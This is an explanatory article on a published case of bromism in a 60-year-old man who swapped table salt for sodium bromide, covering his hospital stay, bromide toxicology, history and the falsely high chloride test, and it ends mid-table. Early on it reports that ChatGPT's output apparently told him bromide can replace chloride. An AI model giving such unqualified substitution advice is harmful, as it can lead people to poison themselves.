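# How doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning in the Seattle man who asked ChatGPT about replacing salt

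## The patient, the hospital stay and the published report

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a poisoning caused by bromide building up in the body, which produces mental, neurological and skin symptoms. The bromide came from sodium bromide, a salt he had bought online and eaten in place of table salt for three months. He switched after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape. He went home after three weeks, and at a check-up two weeks later he was stable without psychiatric medication.

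Everything the public knows about the man's illness comes from one medical paper, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). The paper describes how strange blood results led his doctors to suspect bromide, and how he later told them what he had been eating. Doctors in the early twentieth century knew bromism, or bromide poisoning, well because many common medicines contained bromide. It is now so rare that doctors seldom have reason to think of it when they see a paranoid patient.

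### Table salt and sodium bromide

An ion is an atom or small group of atoms that carries an electric charge because it has gained or lost electrons. A salt is a compound of positive and negative ions whose charges cancel out. Table salt is sodium chloride, which has one negative chloride ion for every positive sodium ion. When it dissolves in water or blood, the sodium and chloride ions separate, and a laboratory can measure each kind on its own. Doctors call these dissolved ions electrolytes.

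Sodium bromide has the same structure as table salt, but with bromide, the ion of bromine, in place of chloride. Kamal Nahas explains in *Diagnostic dilemma*, Live Science's August 2026 retelling of the case, that bromine sits just below chlorine in the periodic table and that their ions are similar in charge and size. Because of this similarity, bromide can replace chloride in the body, where it disrupts how nerve cells work, and can be mistaken for chloride in a common laboratory test.

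Despite their resemblance, sodium bromide cannot replace sodium chloride in food. The body needs chloride to maintain a healthy blood volume and blood pressure, Nicoletta Lanese wrote in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, Live Science's first article on the case. Futurism's *Bro Moment* lists sodium bromide's uses as pesticides, cleaners for pools and hot tubs, and an anticonvulsant for dogs.

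The man wanted to get rid of the chloride in table salt, but the usual medical concern is the sodium, which the swap did not address. Each unit of sodium bromide contains one sodium ion, just as each unit of table salt does. Sodium bromide has less sodium by weight, about 22 per cent against 39 per cent in table salt, only because a bromine atom weighs more than twice as much as a chlorine atom.

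### From the experiment to discharge

Eichenberger and colleagues write that the man had been reading about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find only literature on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. By his own account, he read in ChatGPT's output that bromide can replace chloride. He then ordered sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

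Towards the end of that time he noticed new acne on his face and cherry angiomas, which are small red growths on the skin. He also noticed tiredness, poor sleep, excessive thirst and slight ataxia, a loss of muscle coordination. The doctors who first examined him did not know about any of this. He told them about the neighbour and said he took no medicines or supplements. He may well not have counted the bromide he used as salt as either. He had no psychiatric or medical history. His vital signs and physical examination, including the neurological part, were normal.

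His blood tests showed a chloride reading far above the normal range, although his sodium was normal, and very low phosphate. The charges of the measured ions also did not balance in the usual way. The doctors admitted him to a telemetry bed, where staff can monitor a patient continuously, to track his electrolytes and replace those that were low.

On admission, he said that he followed several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water at home. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered him. The doctors considered a broad range of possible causes, including heavy metals, and consulted Poison Control, a service that advises on suspected poisonings. After those discussions, they considered bromism the most likely explanation.

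Within the first 24 hours, his paranoia grew, and he heard and saw things that were not there. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic drug. Intravenous fluids and electrolytes made him medically stable enough to move to the inpatient psychiatry unit. As he improved, he was able to describe his acne, thirst and other symptoms, and he told the doctors about the sodium bromide.

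In the published account, doctors first suspected bromism because of the man's blood results and their talks with Poison Control, and his own explanation later supported that suspicion. Some retellings reverse this order. S. Packer, a psychiatrist, wrote in *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that the laboratory results did not signal bromism until the man's long exposure to bromine was known.

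Over his three weeks in the hospital, his chloride reading returned to normal and his psychotic symptoms eased. The doctors tapered him off risperidone before he left.

The man's doctors described his mental state as psychosis, which means that a person has lost touch with reality, typically through hallucinations or fixed false beliefs. Dolan (2025) defines it similarly in *His psychosis was a mystery*. Psychosis can come from a primary psychiatric disorder such as schizophrenia, or from a drug, a poison or a physical illness, in which case doctors call it secondary psychosis. When the man arrived, he suspected that his neighbour was poisoning him. A doctor could not dismiss this out of hand, because such poisonings do occasionally happen, and something was in fact poisoning him. His hallucinations and deepening paranoia during the first day made it clear that he was psychotic.

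### One paper and two rounds of news

The report appeared on 5 August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, volume 4, number 8 (DOI 10.7326/aimcc.2024.1260). The American College of Physicians, which publishes the journal with the American Heart Association, describes it as open access and peer-reviewed. Futurism credited the paper to the older *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which is a separate journal.

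Live Science covered the paper that August. In December 2025, Packer listed the *New York Post*, *The Guardian*, NBC News, Fox News, *People* and *USA Today* among the outlets that had run the story.

In August 2026, a year after the case first circulated, Live Science retold it in its "Diagnostic dilemma" series. The reference at the end of the article lists the paper's year as 2026. A reader who starts there could easily think that a second man had poisoned himself the same way or that the doctors had published a new study.

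Neither is true. The year 2026 is a mistake in the reference, which has the same authors, title, volume, issue and identifier as the August 2025 paper. The volume number alone rules out 2026. *Letter From the AIMCC Editors*, by Heudebert, Morin and colleagues (2022), appeared in the journal's first volume in March 2022, so the fourth volume, which contains the paper, is from 2025. Packer had also cited the paper in Psychiatric Times eight months before the retelling came out, and Nahas's article has a bracketed note near the end that the site first covered the case in 2025.

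The date is easy to miss, and other writers have since retold the story without it. Коваленко's *Совет ChatGPT довел 60-летнего мужчину до психоза и галлюцинаций*, a Russian-language story published by the Ukrainian outlet Focus on 6 August 2026, credited Live Science and opened with the man's arrival in hospital as though it were news. Illingworth's newsletter of 14 October 2026, *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, began with an accurate summary of the case that also gives no year.

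The label "Seattle man" also comes from the coverage, as the doctors' narrative names no city. HT World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) says the authors work at the University of Washington in Seattle. Dolan placed the man at a Seattle hospital, and by 2026 the coverage described him as "a 60-year-old man in Seattle". The hospital was very probably in Seattle, since the authors refer to their own institution's laboratory, but where the man lived is a guess.

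### What a report on one patient can show

A case report is a written account by doctors of a single patient. It has no comparison group, and the authors chose the patient because the case was unusual, so nobody can read off from it how often such a thing happens. It is also weak evidence of cause. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* illustrates the difficulty with a different patient, whose delusion involved a chatbot: sleep deprivation and medication were also in the picture, and one history could not separate their effects from the chatbot's. (That patient's illness is an example of chatbot-associated psychosis, meaning delusions that arise or worsen in long conversations with a chatbot. The man with bromism had swallowed a poison, which is a different thing.)

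A single case report can establish that something has happened at least once and describe it closely enough for other doctors to recognise it, so case reports serve as early warnings of rare or new events. How reliable each statement in a report is depends on its source. In this case, a laboratory measured the bromide in the man's blood. He recalled taking sodium bromide for three months, which the measurement supports, but his word is the only evidence of ChatGPT's part in his decision.

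The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 1166* and groups the medical paper with news stories by Gizmodo, Live Science and *The Guardian*. The news stories are accounts of the paper and describe no second patient, so the number of articles doesn't add to the evidence.

### Gaps in the published account

The report does not give the date or even the year of the man's admission. The editors of the AI Incident Database place the hospital stay in 2024 and credit the authors for this, but add that the exact dates were unspecified. The authors inferred from the timeline that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He took sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so those three months cannot have ended before about the end of February 2023. The paper came out in 2025, but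 its identifier contains the number 2024, which is probably the year the authors submitted it, and the man must have been home by then. The stay could therefore have been in 2023 or 2024.

Eichenberger and colleagues do not state how much sodium bromide he ate. Without a daily amount, nobody can check whether three months of such a diet would produce the bromide level in his blood, and other doctors cannot learn from the case what dose is dangerous.

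The report also doesn't give the day on which staff drew the sample for the bromide measurement. It says only that the level was "ultimately" 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the reference range ends at 7.3. A sample from the first hours would show roughly how much bromide was in his blood when he fell ill. Intravenous fluids help the kidneys clear bromide, so if the sample came from a later day of treatment, his level on arrival was higher still.

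The doctors wrote that they had no access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so the exact answer he received is unknown. They also reported that he distilled water at home, but gave no reason. Packer wrote in Psychiatric Times that the man feared contamination, which would be relevant to his state of mind before he took bromide.

The AI Incident Database's copy of the paper is abridged. It leaves out the table of laboratory results and the list of references, and the database's editors refer readers to the journal for both.

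## Bromide and what it does to the body

Bromism takes weeks, months or years to develop. A single large dose of a bromide salt irritates the stomach and usually causes vomiting, but it is not very poisonous. According to IPCS INCHEM's *Bromide Ion*, a 1988 evaluation by a joint expert meeting of two United Nations agencies, a dose of about 3.5 g per kilogram of body weight kills half of a group of rats. People fall ill from much smaller daily doses because the body removes bromide slowly.

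There is no sharp line between harmless and poisonous levels of bromide. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, lists several published thresholds. According to one source, bromism occurs at about 960 mg per litre of blood and death is possible above about 3,200. According to another, anything over 500 is toxic and severe poisoning is expected above 2,000. Bromism has also been reported at levels as low as 40. People with no special exposure have far less bromide in their blood, with 183 samples from healthy people in Queensland averaging 5.3 mg/L. The man's level of 1,700 mg/L was more than 300 times that average and well above both the 500 and 960 mg/L thresholds.

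### From the gut to the nerve cells

Bromide passes from the gut into the blood passively, between the cells of the gut lining, according to *Safety of mineral salt containing potassium and magnesium as a novel food*, another European safety opinion. The best human measurements come from a 1986 experiment in which Vaiseman, Koren and Pencharz gave seven men a single dose of sodium bromide. The European Chemicals Agency's *Background document to the Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling* (2024) reports that the men absorbed on average 96 per cent of the dose within a few hours. Almost all the bromide the Seattle patient sprinkled on his food would therefore have reached his blood.

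Bromide spreads through the blood plasma and the fluid between cells, where most of the body's chloride is also found. It replaces chloride ion for ion. In rats, the two together stay at about 110 millimoles per litre (a millimole is a fixed number of ions, whatever their weight). Bennekou and colleagues describe rats on a very high dose in which bromide had replaced about half the chloride in the plasma, brain, kidneys and liver. The man's bromide level corresponds to 21 millimoles per litre. If the combined total of bromide and chloride in his blood was similar to that in rats, roughly a fifth of it was bromide.

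Bromide enters the brain more slowly than chloride does. The choroid plexus, a membrane in the brain's fluid-filled cavities, pumps bromide back out, but a high enough intake overwhelms the pump. In dogs that had taken bromide for 115 days, the bromide concentration in the fluid around the brain was 77 per cent of that in the blood.

In the brain, bromide seems to make nerve cells less likely to fire. A nerve cell fires when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, opens channels that let chloride into the cell. Chloride is negatively charged, so it makes the inside of the cell more negative and the cell less likely to fire. According to *Bromide* (Gouveia, Mandigers and Cherubini, 2024), a veterinary review of the substance as an epilepsy drug, the evidence suggests that bromide moves through these channels in preference to chloride and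 accumulates in the cell, which strengthens the inhibition. Bromide does not appear to change how cells release, bind or break down GABA.

Stronger inhibition accounts well for drowsiness, slow thinking, and bromide's ability to prevent seizures. It is much less clear why stronger inhibition would also make some people paranoid or cause hallucinations.

### Why it accumulates

The liver does not break bromide down, so the body depends on the kidneys to remove it, which they do slowly. The kidneys filter bromide and chloride out of the blood together, but the small tubes that carry the filtered fluid reabsorb most of both ions, taking back bromide a little more readily than chloride. In the seven volunteers, the kidneys cleared each day only the bromide contained in 26 ml of plasma per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg man, that is about 1.8 litres a day, while the bromide is spread through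 some 29 litres of body fluid.

The result is a half-life of about 12 days, meaning that half of any dose is still in the body 12 days later. (*Bromine toxicological overview*, a British government document, gives a wider range of 12 to 30 days.) Someone who eats the same amount every day adds each new dose to what remains of the earlier ones, and the level climbs until the kidneys remove as much in a day as the person eats. With a 12-day half-life, the level reaches half of its final value after 12 days, three quarters after 24 and about 97 per cent after two months, when the body holds around 17 days' worth of doses.

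*What Happens to All the Bromides?*, an 1897 medical note, reported that a Dr Laubenheimer had measured the bromide in the urine and faeces of epilepsy patients taking sodium bromide. He found that they retained large amounts for the first 14 to 21 days, then excreted bromide nearly as fast as they took it. The build-up lasted longer in a more recent experiment described by Bennekou and colleagues, in which volunteers taking small daily doses of potassium bromide needed six to ten weeks to reach a steady level.

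The man had taken bromide for three months, which is more than seven half-lives. On a normal diet, his bromide level would have been at its highest for some weeks by the time he came to the emergency department, even if he had never increased his dose.

### How a low-chloride diet slows removal

He had set out to remove chloride from his diet. The kidney tubes reabsorb bromide and chloride by the same route, so a large amount of chloride crowds out some of the bromide, which then leaves in the urine. When little chloride comes in, the tubes reabsorb more of the bromide.

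In 1975, Rauws and van Logten measured how strongly chloride intake affects bromide's half-life in the body. They fed 30 female rats sodium bromide for three weeks, then stopped and divided the rats into five groups that received different amounts of chloride. IPCS INCHEM gives bromide's half-life as 2.5 days in the rats that got the most chloride, 3.5 days in those on ordinary food and 25 days in those that got the least. When the half-life is ten times longer, the same daily dose eventually builds up to a level about ten times higher.

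Longer feeding studies confirmed this. Rats on a low-chloride diet needed only about a tenth as much bromide in their feed to reach the same blood levels as rats on normal food, and their levels took 12 weeks to stop rising, compared with three. They also died at lower doses. Six of 20 rats died on low-chloride feed containing 2,000 parts per million of sodium bromide, while one of 20 died on normal feed containing 19,200.

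The effect is smaller in dogs but still large. Trepanier and Babish (1995), in *Effect of dietary chloride content on the elimination of bromide by dogs*, gave beagles a single dose of bromide and found that its half-life fell from 69 days to 24 as the chloride in their food rose from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. Bennekou and colleagues also describe a Tibetan mastiff that had taken potassium bromide for epilepsy since it was a year old. Its owner switched it to a food with 53 per cent less chloride. The dog began to stagger and fall, with 2,800 mg/L of bromide in its blood, and improved as the level returned to its earlier 1,500.

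The evidence in people is thinner. Earlier research has shown that the two ions also compete in human kidneys, and Vaiseman's group warned that a low-salt diet could lengthen bromide's half-life considerably, but nobody seems to have run an experiment like the rat one on volunteers. It is therefore unknown how much the half-life rose in this man.

The animal studies don't separate the effects of chloride from those of sodium. Rauws and van Logten changed chloride by adding table salt to the rats' water, which also changes sodium, and the beagles' food had more of both. *Biological Half-life of Bromide in the Rat Depends Primarily on the Magnitude* suggests that sodium is responsible instead. The half-life fell from about 13.5 days to 4.3 as the rats' sodium intake rose, whichever negative ion came with it. If sodium matters most in humans too, the sodium in the man's new salt might have protected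 him slightly. But four grams of sodium bromide contain only about 0.9 g of sodium, and he was otherwise eating what his doctors called an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet.

Both explanations point the same way for him. His doctors also found a disturbance in his blood's acidity that they attributed to chloride depletion, which suggests that he really was short of chloride. By swapping the salts he took in a slow poison and, at the same time, stopped eating the substance that helps the kidneys remove it. (Doctors treat bromism by giving the chloride back, as salt water into a vein.)

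### An estimate of the dose

Trials in volunteers allow a rough estimate of the man's unreported daily dose. In the best known, *The influence of sodium bromide in man* (1983), Sangster, Blom and colleagues gave healthy people capsules that supplied 0, 4 or 9 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight each day. Seven men and seven women took each dose, the men for 12 weeks and the women for three menstrual cycles. At the highest dose, plasma bromide averaged 344 mg/L in the men and 394 mg/L in the women by the end of the trial.

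The same group ran a smaller trial before this one, at 1 mg/kg for eight weeks, and a larger one in 1986 to try to repeat their results. The levels in the table are from Bennekou and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the level rises in proportion to the dose and that the man weighed 70 kg.

| Trial | Bromide per day | Volunteers | Average level at the end | Dose needed to reach 1,700 mg/L | As sodium bromide, for 70 kg |
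|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 1 mg/kg | women | 78 mg/L | 22 mg/kg | 2.0 g a day |
| First trial | 1 mg/kg | men | 66 mg/L | 26 mg/kg | 2.3 g a day |
| 1983 | 4 mg/kg | women | 244 mg/L | 28 mg/kg | 2.5 g a day |
| 1983 | 4 mg/kg | men | 171 mg/L | 40 mg/kg | 3.6 g a day |
| 1983 | 9 mg/kg | women | 394 mg/L | 39 mg/kg | 3.5 g a day |
| 1983 | 9 mg/kg | men | 344 mg/L | 44 mg/kg | 4.0 g a day |
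| 1986 | 4 mg/kg | women | 257 mg/L | 26 mg/kg | 2.4 g a day |
| 1986 | 9 mg/kg | women | 638 mg/L | 24 mg/kg | 2.2 g a day |

The 1983 results at the highest dose suggest he ate nearly 4 g a day. The 1986 trial used the same dose, but its volunteers ended with far more bromide in their blood, and scaling from their results gives just over 2 g a day. These trials can't narrow the estimate much further than 2 to 4 g a day.

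The clearance figure provides a separate check. At a steady blood level, a person absorbs as much bromide each day as the kidneys remove. With the 26 ml per kilogram that Vaiseman's group measured, keeping the blood at 1,700 mg/L takes about 46 mg/kg of bromide a day, or a little over 4 g of sodium bromide for a 70 kg man. Miller and Kornhauser, also studying healthy volunteers, found a clearance of 17 ml per kilogram, which lowers the estimate to about 2.7 g.

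Proportional scaling is reasonable because blood levels in rats rose in proportion to the dose, except at the very highest doses. The larger errors come from not knowing the bromide's half-life in the man's body or when his blood was sampled. If the lack of chloride had doubled the half-life to 24 days, about 2 g a day would have been enough to produce his blood level, even by the higher of the two clearance calculations. If the sample was taken late in his treatment, he would have eaten more than calculated.

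An intake of 2 to 4 g is plausible for someone using the crystals as table salt, and it is within the range of medicinal doses. Bennekou and colleagues note that doctors who prescribed bromide usually gave no more than 6 g a day, and the smallest dose with a noticeable drug effect is about 0.6 g of bromide. The European authority's tolerable daily intake, 0.4 mg/kg, is far below both doses. The authority set this cautious limit to protect the developing brain from changes in thyroid hormones (bromide interferes with the thyroid's uptake of iodide), and exceeding it does not mean a person will become psychotic.

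Some of Sangster's volunteers felt sick, usually when they took the capsules without food, and a few in the 1983 trial reported sleepiness and poor concentration. Recordings of their brain activity changed slightly but stayed within normal limits. Their highest average bromide level, however, was well under half of the man's.

### Signs of bromism

Mild bromism looks like tiredness because the person is drowsy and cannot concentrate. SAS Centre, a British laboratory service, notes that patients usually become lethargic but may instead have delirium, delusions or hallucinations, and that the condition can progress to coma. Restlessness and headache are also common, and some patients decline mentally in a way that resembles dementia.

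The neurological signs are mostly problems of coordination. Patients may have a tremor, slur their words, walk unsteadily or move their eyes abnormally, and their reflexes may weaken. Bromide also causes rashes that resemble acne and, in some people, larger inflamed lumps. Doctors call this skin disease bromoderma. Many patients lose their appetite, and some become very thin.

The man's acne, fatigue and slight unsteadiness fit this description closely. Thirst, which he also had, is not on the usual lists of symptoms in humans, although vets know it well. Gouveia and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of 23 epileptic dogs drank and urinated more after starting potassium bromide, but those dogs were also taking phenobarbital, which has the same effect.

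Doctors have described the mental illness since the first decades of bromide treatment. *Temporary Insanity, from the Use of Bromide of Potassium*, Bailey's 1870 letter to a medical journal, describes a 17-year-old in Knoxville with epilepsy. His brother, a druggist, had mixed him a medicine containing two bromide salts. The boy's seizures fell from five or more a day to one in three weeks. Within a month he became wildly excited, drove his mother and sister from the house, and ran in circles kicking at people and furniture. The doctor next door blamed the bromide at once. Bailey was less sure that it caused the kicking, because the mixture also contained strychnine.

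A second patient in Bailey's letter shows how easily doctors could miss the cause. This man, who was Black and also had epilepsy, became insane in 1867 while taking potassium bromide two or three times a day. His doctor attributed his insanity to the epilepsy itself, together with excitement over local racial politics and religion.

Seguin (1877), in *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, told a meeting of New York doctors that severe bromism could look like dementia, mania or "general paralysis of the insane", a disease that doctors later traced to syphilis. He described an epilepsy patient who had taken potassium bromide for months in doses of 90 to 120 grains, about 6 to 8 g. The man became violently manic, and the staff of a Paris asylum diagnosed general paralysis. He went home well thirteen days after they stopped the bromide.

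By the 1940s doctors had seen enough of these patients for Max Levin to distinguish four kinds of bromide psychosis. In simple intoxication the patient is dull and forgetful, and in delirium he is confused about where he is and what day it is. A patient with hallucinosis hears or sees things but remains oriented. Levin called the fourth kind transitory schizophrenia, because the patient seems schizophrenic, often with paranoid ideas, until the bromide has left the body.

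### From epilepsy treatment to headache remedy

Sir Charles Locock, Queen Victoria's obstetrician, introduced bromide as a treatment for seizures in 1857. He gave it to young women whose seizures came with their periods or seemed to him hysterical. Gouveia and colleagues call bromide the first effective drug for epilepsy. It remained the only one until 1912, when doctors discovered that phenobarbital also prevents seizures.

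Bromide use soon spread far beyond epilepsy. Seguin complained that doctors and druggists handed out bromides for almost any kind of nervousness or sleeplessness, often for months or years. He thought doctors were justified in deliberately causing mild bromism only to treat epilepsy, and he worried about the legal consequences of causing it in other patients. One of his examples was a patient with bromism who fell asleep in a railway station and was robbed of 400 dollars.

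Manufacturers also sold bromide directly to the public. Their products included Miles Nervine, which dates from 1884, and Bromo-Seltzer, sold from 1888 as a remedy for headaches and hangovers, according to Packer in Psychiatric Times. The everyday sense of "bromide", a soothing cliché, comes from these products. Packer once treated a man with diabetes who was drinking six or seven bottles of Bromo-Seltzer a day. The man's damaged kidneys could not clear the bromide fast enough. He thought a portable X-ray machine was the start of an alien invasion, so he hit a junior doctor.

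Bromo-Seltzer's makers removed the bromide in 1975. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989, and bromism became much rarer. Bromide still has limited medical uses, in children whose epilepsy resists other drugs and in dogs.

### The 8 per cent figure

In their case report on the Seattle man, Eichenberger and colleagues write that bromism "was thought to have contributed to" up to 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. News stories about him often repeated the figure with less caution, stating that bromism once accounted for up to that share.

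*Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) uses the same number differently, to describe blood test results. Citing a 1990 article by Bowers and Onoroski, it reports that up to 8 per cent of psychiatric patients of that period "were found to have elevated serum bromide levels". This figure does not establish what made the patients ill.

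The difference is large because bromide was a standard treatment for insomnia, anxiety and hysteria, so people on their way to a psychiatric hospital were the most likely to have been taking it. Some had surely become psychotic from the drug. Others had a raised level because they or their doctors had tried to calm an existing illness with it, and a third group may have had both an earlier illness and bromism. Doctors cannot tell these patients apart by blood level alone. The words "up to" also suggest that 8 per cent was the highest of several results.

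Packer gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent and adds that well-documented data are hard to find. Bromide was clearly a familiar cause of psychiatric illness a century ago. The 8 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on how often it was responsible, at least where doctors tested their patients, than as a count of people it made mentally ill.

### Where bromide comes from now

Many current medicines are bromide salts, but most contain too little bromide to matter. Rayamajhi and colleagues estimated that an ipratropium inhaler, used for lung disease, delivers a few millionths of a gram of bromide a day. They put the daily amount at 15 to 30 mg for pyridostigmine, which treats the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, and about 28 mg for the cough suppressant dextromethorphan at a normal dose. The man probably took in between 1,500 and 3,100 mg a day, at least 50 times the amount from any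 of these medicines.

Such products therefore usually poison only people who misuse them heavily or are unusually vulnerable. Packer lists people who overdose on dextromethorphan cough syrup, some for its mind-altering effects, and someone who drank two to four litres a day of cola made with brominated vegetable oil. Dead Sea bath salts have poisoned people who swallowed them. New York's poison control centre traced one infant's bromism to Cordial de Monell, an illegally imported teething and colic remedy that contains potassium bromide. Supplements bought online are a newer source, and Packer cites a 2022 report of bromism from them.

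Doctors do not always find the source of the bromide. Rayamajhi and colleagues treated an 82-year-old man who had visual hallucinations, repeated falls and mental decline over two weeks. His bromide level was 1,100 mg/L and then 1,600 mg/L, close to the Seattle patient's. His only known source of bromide was an ipratropium inhaler, but swallowing a whole bottle of the drug would have given him less than 1 mg. His family declined treatment to remove the bromide, and he died at home six weeks after leaving hospital.

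Sodium bromide is mainly an industrial chemical. Companies use it to make oilfield, water-treatment and fine chemicals, according to ECHA. In 2023 the Swedish Chemicals Agency proposed requiring every supplier in the European Union to label it as damaging the nervous system after prolonged or repeated exposure. Until then, suppliers had classified it themselves, and some had listed no hazard.

In Japan, people have been able to buy bromvalerylurea, a sedative that the body breaks down into bromide, without a prescription. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* (Watanabe, Shiga and colleagues, 2025) describes a 19-year-old who increased his dose over nine months from three tablets a day to 24. Those 24 tablets contained 2,000 mg of the drug, which could release up to about 700 mg of bromide.

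He suddenly stopped taking the sedative. A week later he was hearing loud music and seeing large spiders, and he had a seizure. Watanabe and colleagues attributed these symptoms to sedative withdrawal, not bromide, and he recovered on diazepam, a drug that eases such withdrawal. A patient with bromide in his blood can therefore hallucinate for another reason. By the time the man reached hospital, the sedative had disappeared from his blood, but his chloride reading was above 150 millimoles per litre, the instrument's upper limit, and stayed there until the fourth day. The doctors did not measure his bromide directly but inferred it from the implausibly high chloride reading.

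## The blood test that pointed to bromide

The man's first blood tests showed 126 millimoles of chloride per litre (mmol/L), above the normal range of 98 to 108. High chloride, or hyperchloremia, usually comes with dehydration, kidney disease or a large infusion of salt water. Dehydration normally raises sodium as well, but his sodium was normal at 141. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was also normal.

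Bromide in the sample had falsely raised the chloride reading, an error called pseudohyperchloremia. The man's true chloride was very probably below normal. His doctors recognised the error from the anion gap, a subtraction they more often use to look for unexpected acids in the blood.

### Calculating the anion gap

Blood contains equal amounts of positive and negative charge. *Evaluating a low anion gap* (Haber, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023) lists the ions on each side. Sodium carries most of the positive charge, and potassium, calcium and magnesium carry a little. Chloride and bicarbonate carry most of the negative charge, and proteins, phosphate, sulfate and organic acids carry the rest.

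Laboratories routinely measure sodium, chloride and bicarbonate, and the anion gap is the difference between them:

anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate)

The usual unit is the milliequivalent per litre (mEq/L), which counts charges. For ions with a single charge, such as these three, the number is the same in millimoles per litre.

Since all the charges in blood balance, the gap must also equal the difference between the ions that the formula leaves out:

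anion gap = other negative ions − other positive ions

The other negative ions normally carry slightly more charge than the other positive ones, so the gap is a small positive number. Haber and colleagues give the normal range as 3 to 9 mEq/L. It was 8 to 16 until the 1980s, when laboratories adopted new tests. Albumin, the most abundant protein in blood, accounts for about three quarters of the gap, according to *Mind the Gap* (2015), a toxicology case study.

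The man's bicarbonate was 36, so his gap was:

141 − (126 + 36) = −21 mEq/L

### Why the chloride reading had to be wrong

If all three measurements had been right, the other positive ions in his blood would have exceeded the other negative ones by 21 mEq/L. The ordinary contents of blood can hardly produce such a result. Blood normally has 4 grams of albumin per decilitre, and Haber and colleagues lower the expected gap by 2.5 mEq/L for each gram missing. A person with no albumin would therefore have a gap only 10 mEq/L lower than usual, or about −4. Potassium, calcium and magnesium normally total only about 11 mEq/L, and a person would die long before these levels rose enough to bring the gap down to −21.

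A strongly negative gap therefore means that either the blood contains a large amount of an unusual positively charged substance, such as lithium, or one of the three measurements is wrong. Measurement error is the most common reason for a low gap, and Haber and colleagues advise doctors to repeat the test first. Repeating the test reveals an error caused by a mishandled sample, but not one caused by an interfering substance, which distorts both results in the same way.

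An error in the sodium reading was unlikely to explain his abnormal anion gap. Tsuda, Umeki and colleagues (2024) note in *Two cases of chronic bromvalerylurea intoxication diagnosed from pseudo-hyperclemia* that sodium sensors are highly specific and that other substances affect them little. For his gap to be 6, in the middle of the normal range, his sodium would have had to be 168, which is dangerously high.

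The man's bicarbonate really was high. Woody, Turley and Brewster (1990) reported that bromide falsely raises bicarbonate as well as chloride readings on some analysers, so the first figure could have been wrong. But he also had a blood gas test, which calculates bicarbonate from the blood's acidity and carbon dioxide, and it gave almost the same result, 35.

That made a true chloride of 126 impossible to believe. When chloride rises and sodium does not, another negative ion has to fall, in practice mostly bicarbonate. With a sodium of 141 and an anion gap of 6, a chloride of 126 would mean a bicarbonate of only 9, a level seen in severe acidosis, but his was four times that.

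The positive and negative charges in the man's blood balanced throughout. Every bromide ion he ate came with a positive sodium ion, and as bromide accumulated over the three months, it took the place of chloride. Live Science was therefore wrong to write, in its August 2026 retelling, that his blood was "too negatively charged overall" because a negatively charged poison had built up faster than his body could adjust. An excess of 21 mEq/L in five litres of blood would amount to about 10,000 coulombs, as much charge as several hundred typical lightning strokes. The negative number came from subtracting a false chloride reading from a correct sodium reading. The same article correctly explains later that the chloride test had detected another ion.

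A doctor who believed the high chloride reading could have harmed the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Pseudohyperchloremia caused by the long-term use of phenobarbital and sodium bromide compound* that patients may receive needless treatment to lower their chloride. In someone with bromism, that treatment would slow the removal of bromide from the body.

### How bromide inflates the reading

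The laboratory that tested the man's blood, like most hospital laboratories, measures chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor whose voltage depends on how much of a particular ion is in the sample. Many chloride electrodes have a plastic membrane containing quaternary ammonium salts, oily molecules with a permanent positive charge. Chloride ions from the sample pair up with these molecules at the membrane's surface and change the voltage across it. The instrument, calibrated with solutions of known chloride content, measures this voltage against a reference electrode and converts it into a concentration.

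The voltage depends on the logarithm of the chloride concentration, and a tenfold change in concentration shifts it by about 60 millivolts. The voltages for a normal reading of 100 and the man's 126 differ by only about 6 millivolts.

Bromide pairs with the same molecules, and does so more readily than chloride. An ion in water is surrounded by water molecules, most of which it has to shed before it can enter an oily membrane. Bromide is slightly larger than chloride and holds its water less tightly, so it enters more easily. (Jiang and colleagues write that interfering ions have higher hydration energies than chloride. That is true only if the energies are written as negative numbers, as chemists often do. Bromide takes less energy to strip of its water.)

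Other electrodes have a surface of solid silver chloride. Bromide in the sample interferes with these too. Silver bromide is less soluble than silver chloride, so the bromide tends to replace the chloride on the surface.

For either type, a simple formula describes the result approximately:

chloride reading = true chloride + k × bromide

The selectivity coefficient, k, is the amount each unit of bromide adds to the reading. Healthy people have too little bromide in their blood for this to make a practical difference, but the man had 21 mmol/L.

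Bromide replaces chloride one for one, so the reading would not change if the electrode responded equally to both. In the formula, the reading rises only when k is greater than 1.

### How far analysers differ

Jiang and colleagues used four instruments to test the chloride of a 34-year-old woman in Shenzhen. She had taken epilepsy tablets three times a day for six months. Each tablet contained 100 mg of sodium bromide along with phenobarbital. The first reading was 130 mmol/L. The laboratory checked its reagents and quality controls, repeated the test and got the same result. She had no symptoms of high chloride, so the staff tried other machines.

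| Instrument | Method | Sample | Chloride, mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITROS 5600 | Electrode, undiluted sample | Serum | 130 |
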